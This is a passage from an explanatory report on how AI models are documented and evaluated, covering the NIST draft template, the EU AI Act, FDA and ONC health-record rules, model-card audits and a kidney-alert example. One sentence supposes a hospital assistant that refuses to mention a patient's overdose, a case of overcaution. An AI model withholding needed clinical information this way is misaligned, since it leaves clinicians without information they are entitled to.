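| Performance after deployment | Optional |
| Incident reports | Recommended if the model was in use before this version of the document |
| Explainability | Optional |

The first kidney record would nearly conform to the default profile. The company would have to add the licence terms and a version number for the document itself, but it would not have to include a threshold, test site or confidence interval.

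The rule on residual risk is also weak. Under it, a provider should analyse risks if the model, or one like it, has already caused documented harm. The rule is therefore weakest for new kinds of model, with which buyers have the least experience.

The default profile is stricter about datasets than about models. If a dataset is meant for a defined task, the provider must describe how it checked the data's quality and suitability. For a model meant for a defined task, the equivalent information is only recommended. Amironesei and Dunietz give no reason for the difference, and it is hard to think of a good one, since the hospital will use the model, rather than the dataset, on its patients.

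The explainability subfield is part of the profile's design field, not its evaluation field. It covers "any efforts" to make how the model produces outputs understandable to people. The kidney company could fill in this subfield by writing that it uses SHAP. The company could report its two tests of the explanations elsewhere in the document, but the profile has no specific place for them, so a buyer comparing several vendors' documents could not expect to find such results.

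### A model is not the whole system

The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, and excludes components that act on its output. In the kidney example, this leaves out the threshold, the screen where the nurse sees the alert, and the procedure that selects the three reasons. A company may describe these anyway, but a template that covered them would be more useful to a hospital. The 2018 model card at least had an entry for the threshold.

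NIST says that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, so it has left them to future work. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In the July draft, NIST keeps the narrower scope but invites suggestions on how to include more components without covering entire systems.

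NIST's definition also means that when hospitals each train a model on their own records, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model, each ends up with a different model, because training changes the parameters. The provider's record then describes the design and the results elsewhere, but not the model that any particular hospital runs. That hospital would need to write its own record of testing and refer to the provider's for background. It could put this reference in the default profile's optional subfield for the earlier models from which a model was derived.

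Profiles may turn out to be the most useful part of the draft, because anyone can write one. A group of hospitals could publish a profile that requires test sites, dates, thresholds, subgroup results and confidence intervals, and adds a field for tests of explanations. The hospitals could then buy only from vendors that conform to it. Together they would have far more influence over vendors than a single hospital would.

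The text may still change. NIST asked reviewers of its *Extended Outline* (2025) how to incorporate descriptions of testing, and the subfields for evaluation are its current answer. NIST accepted comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 and plans another revision, which it calls "possibly final". It had not published that revision as of early November.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is compulsory, although the Digital Omnibus has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. These duties cover the whole system, including the threshold and the nurse's screen as well as the model. The Act divides the provider's record into a part for deployers and a part for the authorities.

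Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, including its metrics, that the provider tested and that users can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they include the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data.

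If the kidney alert counted as high-risk, the first record would clearly fall short of Article 13, and the second would supply much of what the article requires. The company could still argue that the words "where appropriate" allow it to leave out a separate result for older patients, and the hospital would have trouble disputing this without knowing the result.

Annex IV lists the contents of a more detailed technical file, which the provider keeps for the authorities. It includes:

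- the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the test data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, and why they suit the system
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after its release

The signed reports are the Act's best protection against a company leaving the test at the fourth hospital out of the file. The omission would break the law, and someone would have signed the incomplete version. But the hospital has no general right to read the file, so it depends on an authority or assessor to notice.

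Explanations get much less attention than accuracy. Where applicable, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and to include information that helps deployers interpret that output. It does not specifically require providers to report the results of any test of whether the explanations are faithful or useful. A provider could describe the three reasons on the nurse's screen in detail without reporting that those reasons had failed to help nurses.

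### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, different rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. Article 53 requires the provider to document its testing process and evaluation results, along with the information in Annex XI, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of models that pose a *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, must also document their evaluation strategies, criteria and metrics, how they identified the model's limitations, and any adversarial testing. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

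Annex XII lists what a provider must give to companies that build on its model. The list covers the model's tasks, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and the data used for training and testing, but not evaluation results. Article 53 requires the documentation to give these companies a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, which is hard to achieve without results. If a company builds a hospital assistant on a language model whose provider supplies no results, it has only that general phrase to rely on.

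The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines much of the two annexes. Each entry states whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The form deals mostly with the model's properties, data, computing power and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk report their risk tests to the AI Office in a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report. A company building a hospital assistant will often learn more about testing from the provider's public system card.

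### The FDA's model card for medical devices

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, including an example model card. The draft advised manufacturers to tell users about the data behind the model, its performance, its known limitations and any monitoring. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, and this draft covers only software the agency regulates as a medical device. A 2024 US rule for certified health record software separately lists facts about predictive models, called source attributes.

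The draft card is closer to what a hospital needs than NIST's template is, because it describes a particular device for a particular clinical use. A company that wants to sell such a device usually has to show the FDA its test results anyway, so giving hospitals a well-organised summary adds little work.

### Reporting tests of dangerous capabilities

The most exacting standard for reporting a single test comes from a very different field. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out how AI developers should report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The intended readers are outside experts who want to judge the evidence. The standard is voluntary and has 28 criteria in six groups:

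- *Threat relevance:* what danger the test concerns, what scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question
- *Test construction:* the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers
- *Elicitation:* the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance
- *Performance:* typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
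- *Baseline:* how well people did on the same test, or another point of comparison
- *Interpretation:* the developer's conclusions, what evidence would overturn them, and any notable disagreement about them

A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each one it partly satisfies and none otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

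*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows why such details matter. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no improvement. The models had to choose one correct answer to each question. When the test's creators ran a harder version, in which the models had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the difference. OpenAI could not have followed the creators' recommendation to use the harder version, because they made it only after the report came out. Still, a reader who did not know about the two formats could wrongly conclude that o3 was no better than o1 on the test's material.

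Comparing a model with people can also change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models on six tests of this kind. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The second kidney record would lose marks under these criteria. It has no baseline, so a hospital can't tell whether ward staff would have noticed 80% of the cases without an alert. It also gives no example of a patient, a score and the reasons shown to the nurse. A doctor might learn more about the alert from such an example than from several of the other entries. The record would get credit for setting its pass mark in advance, because a company that has already seen a sensitivity of 80% can always choose a pass mark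 it has met.

Developers seem reluctant to commit themselves in this way. Reed and colleagues examined the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. None gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. All three failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison.

STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. This is a sensible limit for a documentation standard, but it means that a high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe.

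### The standards compared

| Text | Main readers | Test results | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2018) | Anyone considering the model | Results by group, with thresholds and intervals | No |
| NIST's AI 300-1 draft | The public | Optional in the base template, recommended in the default profile | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Accuracy and its metrics; results by group where appropriate | Yes, from the postponed dates |
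| AI Act, Annex IV | Authorities | Full procedures, logs and signed reports | Yes, from the postponed dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities | Evaluation results, with more detail for systemic risk | Yes |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Companies building on a general-purpose model | No specific entry | Yes |
| Code of Practice form | The same authorities and companies | Mostly in a separate report | No |
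| FDA draft model card | Users of medical devices | Performance and limitations | No |
| STREAM | Outside experts | Detailed results, baselines and interpretation | No |

Under the compulsory texts, authorities receive the most detailed evidence, while the texts that give buyers the most detail are voluntary. A buyer can partly correct this through its contract. For example, the hospital could require the company to supply everything in the second record, promise that it has left out no completed test, and send an update whenever the model changes. The hospital still could not check the promise directly, but it would have a legal claim if it later discovered the fourth test.

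### Trade secrets and misuse

Providers often object that detailed documentation would expose trade secrets. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked NIST to protect proprietary information and adopt tiers of disclosure. Under BSA's proposal, regulators could get the most information. Companies that integrate or adapt a model would get enough technical detail to judge whether it suits their use, and the public would get a plain-language overview.

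Tiers make sense for training data and methods, which competitors could copy, but much less sense for test results. A competitor learns little about how to build a kidney alert from its test sites, dates, threshold and error rates. The company may find it commercially embarrassing to disclose that its alert misses a quarter of cases among older patients, but that isn't a trade secret. If a detail is sensitive, the company can show it to a hospital under a confidentiality agreement.

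A tiered system would give the least information to the person with the most at stake. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its model card to seek a remedy. To do that, a patient whose kidney injury went unnoticed would need the model's test result for her age group, which a general overview might not include.

The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold information, though its strength depends on the model. Publishing the kidney alert's threshold is harmless, but publishing the threshold of a bank's fraud detector would help a thief stay below it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or make the evaluation less valid. An evaluation becomes less valid when its published questions end up in a later model's training data,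 because the model may then score well only because it was trained on the answers.

McCaslin and colleagues propose letting a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its report without losing credit if it shows that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. The developer can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts removed, so that readers can judge how difficult the task is. A bank could likewise have an outside auditor confirm its fraud detector's threshold and error rates.

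### Length and staleness

A record can also be too long to be useful. The 2018 model card was meant to fit on two pages, and few hospital managers will want to read 70 fields about every model they buy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warns that transparency becomes "performative" if people outside the field cannot understand the documents. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest writing different versions for different readers or letting readers open further detail when they need it, but note that each extra version adds maintenance work.

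Software may reduce that work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that combines information about models, benchmarks and individual test runs into one record, then displays it differently for researchers and other readers. It also flags problems such as missing documentation or scores that are not comparable. The tool covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models. Because it gathers published results, it can't include tests that nobody ran or reported.

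The nurse using the kidney alert needs very little of the record. A note on the screen that the alert is less reliable for transplant recipients would be more useful to her than a link to the full document. The managers who decide whether to buy the alert need the whole second record, which would still fit on two pages.

Longer records also go out of date more easily. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 gave much more even results. The card for version 1 would badly mislead a website using version 5. The NIST draft therefore requires enough information to identify the model. It also requires a version number for the document, because a provider may correct a record without changing the model.

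A record can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The kidney test ended in June 2025. If the hospital's laboratory changes how it measures creatinine in 2027, the record will still describe the test accurately, but its results may no longer apply at the hospital. The provider can't anticipate every such change, but it can list those most likely to matter, such as a new threshold, a new laboratory method or a missing input, and advise hospitals to repeat the test when one occurs.

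## What published documentation contains, and whether its readers use it

Most published model documentation looks more like the short record of the kidney alert than the long one. The largest body of evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for anyone to download. Each model has a page where its developer can post a model card.

In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 of these cards, collected in 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about one in six had a section on limitations, and a similar share had one on evaluation.

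Cards have since become more common, but they are usually short. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the site and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. They also traced which models developers had adapted from others, for instance by training a general language model further on medical text. Cards tended to get shorter with each adaptation, and developers relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

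Deployers need more documentation for an adapted model than for the original, because the original developer's test results may not apply after adaptation. A hospital that chooses the medical version of a model over the general one may get a model that performs better but is less well documented.

A card's length also doesn't show what it covers. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 topics and marked each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and some evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and unsuitable uses, though often superficially. More than 80% left out interpretability, the topic under which a developer would be most likely to describe how to explain the model's outputs. The share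 of cards that report a test of an explanation must be smaller than the share that cover interpretability, since a developer can describe a method without having tested it.

The two audits differ greatly on evaluation, which about one card in six covered in 2022 and more than nine in ten covered in 2025. Developers may have improved, but part of the gap is probably due to the audits' different methods. Liang and colleagues analysed every card they could collect, including those for obscure models, and checked for a section on evaluation. Mamirov and colleagues took a small sample and looked for the information anywhere in the card. A card with one accuracy figure in its opening paragraph could therefore count as covering evaluation in the second audit but not in the first.

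Cards are also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their sample, including 97 for information about use and 52 for evaluation. A buyer who searches several vendors' cards for "limitations" could easily miss a warning that one vendor put under another heading.

### Two scores for one company

Some audits score companies' documentation instead of counting model cards. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models. Software searched the web for relevant documents, and three language models voted on how complete each item was. The exercise cost less than $3. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

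The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave a very different result in the same month. Its December 2025 edition checked 13 companies against 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

Both results for xAI could be right, because the two projects count different things. Mamirov and colleagues assign 45% of the total to safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with weapons or hacking. The Index also covers training data, computing power and what happens after a model's release. A hospital can't learn much from either total. The list Mamirov and colleagues used has no item for accuracy on the model's intended task or for explanations, so a provider could get full marks without reporting either.

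The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive.

Documentation can reasonably omit an item that does not apply to the model. In the scoring of 50 models, the models lost the most points on tests of deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200. But the sample included vision models, and a test for deception would make little sense for a program that only labels photographs.

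### Medical devices

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most medical devices it clears. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 items. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries gave no performance figure.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined what the summaries for 692 devices reported about the people in the tests. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, and about 18% reported age. A hospital with many older patients could not have found the kidney alert's weakness from a summary that omitted age, as most of these did.

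The gaps don't show that manufacturers skipped the tests, since the FDA sees much more than it publishes. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the rest, but it has to know what to ask for.

### A filled field and a true one

All these audits check only whether information is present, not whether it is correct. In the short kidney record, the company states a use and an accuracy of 88%. A simple count would give it credit for two topics, but a stricter coder would mark both as superficial. The long record would score just as well if the company had invented its sensitivity figure.

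Outside studies of Epic's prediction tools found worse performance than the company had reported, and an audit of the company's documents alone would have missed the difference. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found a similar gap between providers' claims and independent results on Hugging Face.

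Information can also be true but insufficient. An AUROC of 0.85 from three teaching hospitals fills the evaluation field, but a rural hospital still can't tell how many of its alerts would be false. An audit could test sufficiency by giving readers a list of questions, like the ten the new hospital asked about the kidney alert, and counting how many they could answer correctly from the record. That would take more work than counting headings, but it would measure something a buyer needs.

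Software that writes model cards will make simple counts less informative. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model write cards for 48 models from their published files and papers. About 54% of the cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had an error in one section. Some errors came from speculation, and others from citing sources that did not support the text.

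These cases were favourable because Toma and colleagues had chosen popular models with long existing cards, and the quality of the new cards depended heavily on whether the model had an accompanying paper. An undocumented model is less likely to have a paper. If the software guesses at such a model's limitations, an audit that counts sections will still record the new card as an improvement.

### What deployers of open-weight models lack

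Chae and colleagues examined model cards from the deployer's perspective. They studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, and 75% had fields specifically about safety. The researchers also searched the cards for words connected with the risks in NIST's guide to generative AI, and found words about harmful bias in 183 of them. This count would include a card that mentions bias only to say that the developer never tested for it.

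Suppose a hospital wants to build an assistant for discharge letters on one of these models. It would probably find a model card with a safety section, but in many cases that section would contain only a general warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content. The hospital would not learn which tests the developer ran, what went wrong in them, or what kind of conversation makes the safeguards fail, so it couldn't repeat the tests on its own version.

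The hospital would also struggle to find out where the model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of its answers, but Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. If the assistant refused to mention a patient's overdose, the hospital could not tell whether that behaviour came from an earlier model, or which other behaviours might have come with it.

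The rules on use are no clearer. Documentation for only 21% of the 500 models referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has published one, but its model cards and licences don't mention it. Most Qwen models come with a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. A hospital could read everything on a model's page without learning that Alibaba objects to the way the hospital plans to use it.

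Chae and colleagues propose a new card that would disclose a model's ancestry, the sources of its safety training, and its observed behaviour under realistic attempts at misuse. They treat benchmark scores as optional and leave out what they call abstract principles, including explainability, in favour of verifiable facts.

The emphasis on checkable facts is right, and claims about explainability can be checkable too. "In 500 alerts, resetting the three listed inputs stopped 62%" is as easy to check as a model's ancestry. Knowing the ancestry can help the hospital decide where to look for problems, but it is a poor substitute for test results because it does not show how often the assistant will leave a drug out of a discharge letter.

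The proposal also depends on developers reporting honestly. Chae and colleagues accept this, but argue that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if the card, the use policy and the licence all had to agree. Three consistent documents from the same company are still weak protection against a false test result. Chae and colleagues also suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting site, which would give stronger protection.

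### Studies of people who read the documents

Researchers have studied the documents much more than their readers. The most direct experiment concerns datasheets, which describe datasets much as model cards describe models. Boyd (2021) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while working with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The eleven who received a datasheet opened and used it, and they raised the problems earlier and more often than the engineers without one.

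This is encouraging, but the engineers had few other documents to read and knew a researcher was watching. The main result was also about what they noticed, and engineers may still use data after noticing a problem with it.

Crisan and colleagues (2022) were concerned that developers write model cards mainly for other specialists. They interviewed 30 people, some experts and some analysts without formal training in machine learning, as they tried ordinary cards and interactive ones that let them test the model on their own examples. The study is useful for designing better cards, but it collected people's reactions and did not measure whether anyone chose a more suitable model.

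Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring how documentation affects which models people choose. They wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Some people may have preferred a documented model, or the new cards may have made the models easier to find and run. Neither explanation would show that the extra users had picked the right model for their purpose.

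By contrast, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of words about risk in its card. They conclude that user demand does not drive this kind of documentation. Their study is a poor test of this, because all 500 models were already popular and counting keywords is a crude way to measure quality. The two findings are also compatible, since users might want instructions and examples but pay little attention to sections on risk.

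None of these studies followed a hospital or bank through a purchase. That gap mattered in the United States when the government decided whether to keep a rule requiring documentation for hospitals.

### A federal rule on predictive tools in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for certain Medicare programmes, and nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use it.

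ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added requirements for software that included predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool they supplied. These covered who had developed and funded the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, training data, known risks, performance, any external validation, and monitoring plans. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

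HTI-1 required disclosure and let vendors choose which tests to run. Vendors did not have to arrange external validation, but a buyer could still learn something from its absence, as with the "untested" entries in the long kidney record.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC gave four reasons, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quoted and answered in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026).

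| ONC's reason | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and no public evidence shows that anyone had opened it | Hospitals want the information, and ONC should improve cards that are hard to use |
| No published research shows that the requirement improved how organisations evaluate or use AI | A lack of research does not justify giving up on transparency |
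| Other companies that sell health AI do not face the same requirement | Certification influences the whole industry, so removing the requirement would lower standards for everyone |
| Removing the burden will encourage innovation | Trustworthy information encourages adoption, and hospitals will bear the burden that vendors shed |

ONC wrote that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. California replied by citing the inquiry into hospitals that it had begun in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased. They also said vendors kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this reduced bias.

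The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information and wanted more, but much weaker evidence that HTI-1 had helped. The inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to comply, and people who call transparency important in a survey may never open a model card. California gave no example of a hospital that had rejected a tool or changed how it used one because of a source attribute.

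Its strongest argument is that the source attributes helped hospitals meet a separate legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. The source attributes included the use of demographic data, so a hospital could readily identify such tools. Without the attributes, it has to question each vendor.

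### The final rule

ONC completed HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 criteria instead of the planned 34 and revised seven, but still dropped the model cards and the related risk management duties. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review for Congress by its audit office, GAO. The model card requirement will have lasted just under two years.

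Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most commenters opposed dropping the model cards. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency, but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. But many decision tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and the discrimination rule does not require a vendor to publish a tool's accuracy.

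The government expects HTI-5 to save software developers $1.55 billion. As Pennic reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), this is the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. It covers every change in the rule, so it is not an estimate of what the model cards cost. A hospital that now has to negotiate for the same information will also have costs that count against this saving.

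By contrast, ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected to its proposal to remove them. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that providers feared having to check for these features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed defends the distinction, arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas the market can decide how vendors should explain their AI.

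That distinction is hard to maintain for test results. A hospital can see how a vendor presents its explanations, but it can't see which patients the vendor tested the tool on or whether anyone outside the company repeated the test. A large health system may be able to insist on the 31 attributes in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a vendor may refuse a rural hospital that asks for them, much as Canadian banks feared vendors would refuse them.

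### From "little used" to "not useful"

To justify removing the requirement, ONC infers from a lack of recorded use that the source attributes lack value, but the evidence about use is weak. Vendors had been subject to the requirement for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it, and hospitals may go years between major software purchases. ONC cited the absence of public evidence, but nobody seems to have published a systematic count. Vendors could have counted how often users opened the source attributes, and ONC could have asked for those figures before deciding.

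Even if the figures had confirmed that almost nobody opened the attributes, whether the documentation's readers use it would still depend on who those readers are. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 clinicians and a five-person committee that approves predictive tools. If the committee studied every tool's attributes and no clinician looked at them, only about one in 800 of these people would have used them, yet every purchase could have depended on them. Several commenters told ONC that the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams.

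Nurses need very little of such a record, so their not opening it is a reason to remove it from their screens but not to take it away from the committee. HTI-1 allowed vendors to provide the information through a link instead of a permanent display, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC could have kept a single public document for each tool and dropped the requirement to build it into the software.

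Records can also be valuable on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained records showing problems that the government had not announced, including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Hardly anyone had seen these records before the lawsuit, so judging them by their number of readers would have made them seem worthless.

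A disclosure duty might lead to more testing even if nobody reads the disclosures, because a vendor might run an external test to avoid the embarrassment of reporting that it had none. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that HTI-1 had that effect. A study could compare how many tools had external validation before and after January 2025, with uncertified vendors as a comparison group.

None of this proves ONC wrong about the benefits. Chae and colleagues discuss earlier research in which compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often failed to inform people and imposed unnecessary costs. They reply that model cards are meant for more expert readers than consumer notices are. Many developers who download open-weight models and some large hospitals have that expertise, but a hospital with no data scientist has much less and may be the least able to interpret a record. Such a hospital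 might benefit more from one reliable local test, or from a larger hospital's opinion, than from 31 fields it can't assess.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities before anyone writes another rule. Researchers could ask 60 hospital committees to choose between two kidney alerts. One alert has higher overall accuracy but needs blood results within two hours, which half of the hospitals can't provide. All the committees would get the vendors' brochures. A third would also get the full records, and another third would get a one-page summary of the records. The researchers would count how many committees chose the alert that suited their laboratory, and how many asked for a local trial before buying. If the summary made a difference but the full records didn't, the problem would be the format. If neither helped, ONC's conclusion would have the evidence it lacked in 2026.

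## What happens when a tested model moves to a new setting

Suppose the company with the kidney alert sells it to two hospitals. At one, 20% of ward patients develop acute kidney injury, as in the company's own test. At the other, only 2% do. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, 1,000 patients at each hospital produce these results:

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% affected | 2% affected |
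|---|---|---|
| Affected patients | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Unaffected patients | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 160 / 240 = 67% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

At the hospital with few cases, six out of seven alerts are false, although the model separates affected from unaffected patients exactly as well as before. A buyer that knows its own rate of kidney injury can work this out before it signs a contract:

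share right = (sensitivity × rate) / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and often they don't. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The last column below shows the formula's result for each age group, using the model's overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 88%.

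| Age | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were right | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 3% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 12% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 27% |

The predictions are in the wrong order. Sepsis was ten times as common among the oldest patients, but the model also flagged nearly a third of the patients in that group who never developed it. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would have expected its alerts to be more reliable than usual, when they would have been less reliable.

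### What can change in a move

A move can change three things, and a deployer's chances of correcting for them from documentation alone are very different.

- *The patients.* The new hospital may see older or sicker people, or fewer cases.
- *The inputs.* Another scanner, laboratory method or charting habit may give the same patient different data.
- *The outcome.* "Kidney injury" or "default" may mean something else locally.

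A change in the mix of patients is the easiest to adjust for by calculation, provided the record gives results by group. The kidney alert caught 84% of cases in patients under 75 and 74% in older patients. If 70% of a hospital's cases are in the older group, it should expect the alert to catch 0.3 × 84 + 0.7 × 74 = 77% of cases. The hospital can't estimate false alerts this way, because sensitivity is the only result the company reported by age.

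Documentation of a model's inputs helps with simple mismatches, such as creatinine in different units, but a hospital can't learn from it how the model handles a scanner that nobody has tested it on.

A good record shows a hospital whether its definition of the outcome differs from the model provider's, but it doesn't remove the difference. Among the Mass General Brigham encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, 5,832 counted as sepsis under the research definition and 2,366 under the definition used for US quality reporting. A hospital that uses a different definition from the provider's has to label its own past cases and measure the model's performance again.

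### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. An outside test on stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 produced an AUROC of 0.63.

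The Michigan researchers also compared the model with the doctors. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 183 of those, about one in 38, involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it covers every threshold.

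Much of the gap came from timing. When Epic developed the model, it defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests (University of Michigan). The Michigan team discarded scores from after that moment. In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024)). The model was largely recognising patients whom doctors had already begun to investigate.

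A deployer could not have foreseen this from Epic's accuracy range. Epic's definition of onset contained a warning, but only a reader who thought to ask what the model could do before anyone had ordered a test would have noticed it. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

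### The second version

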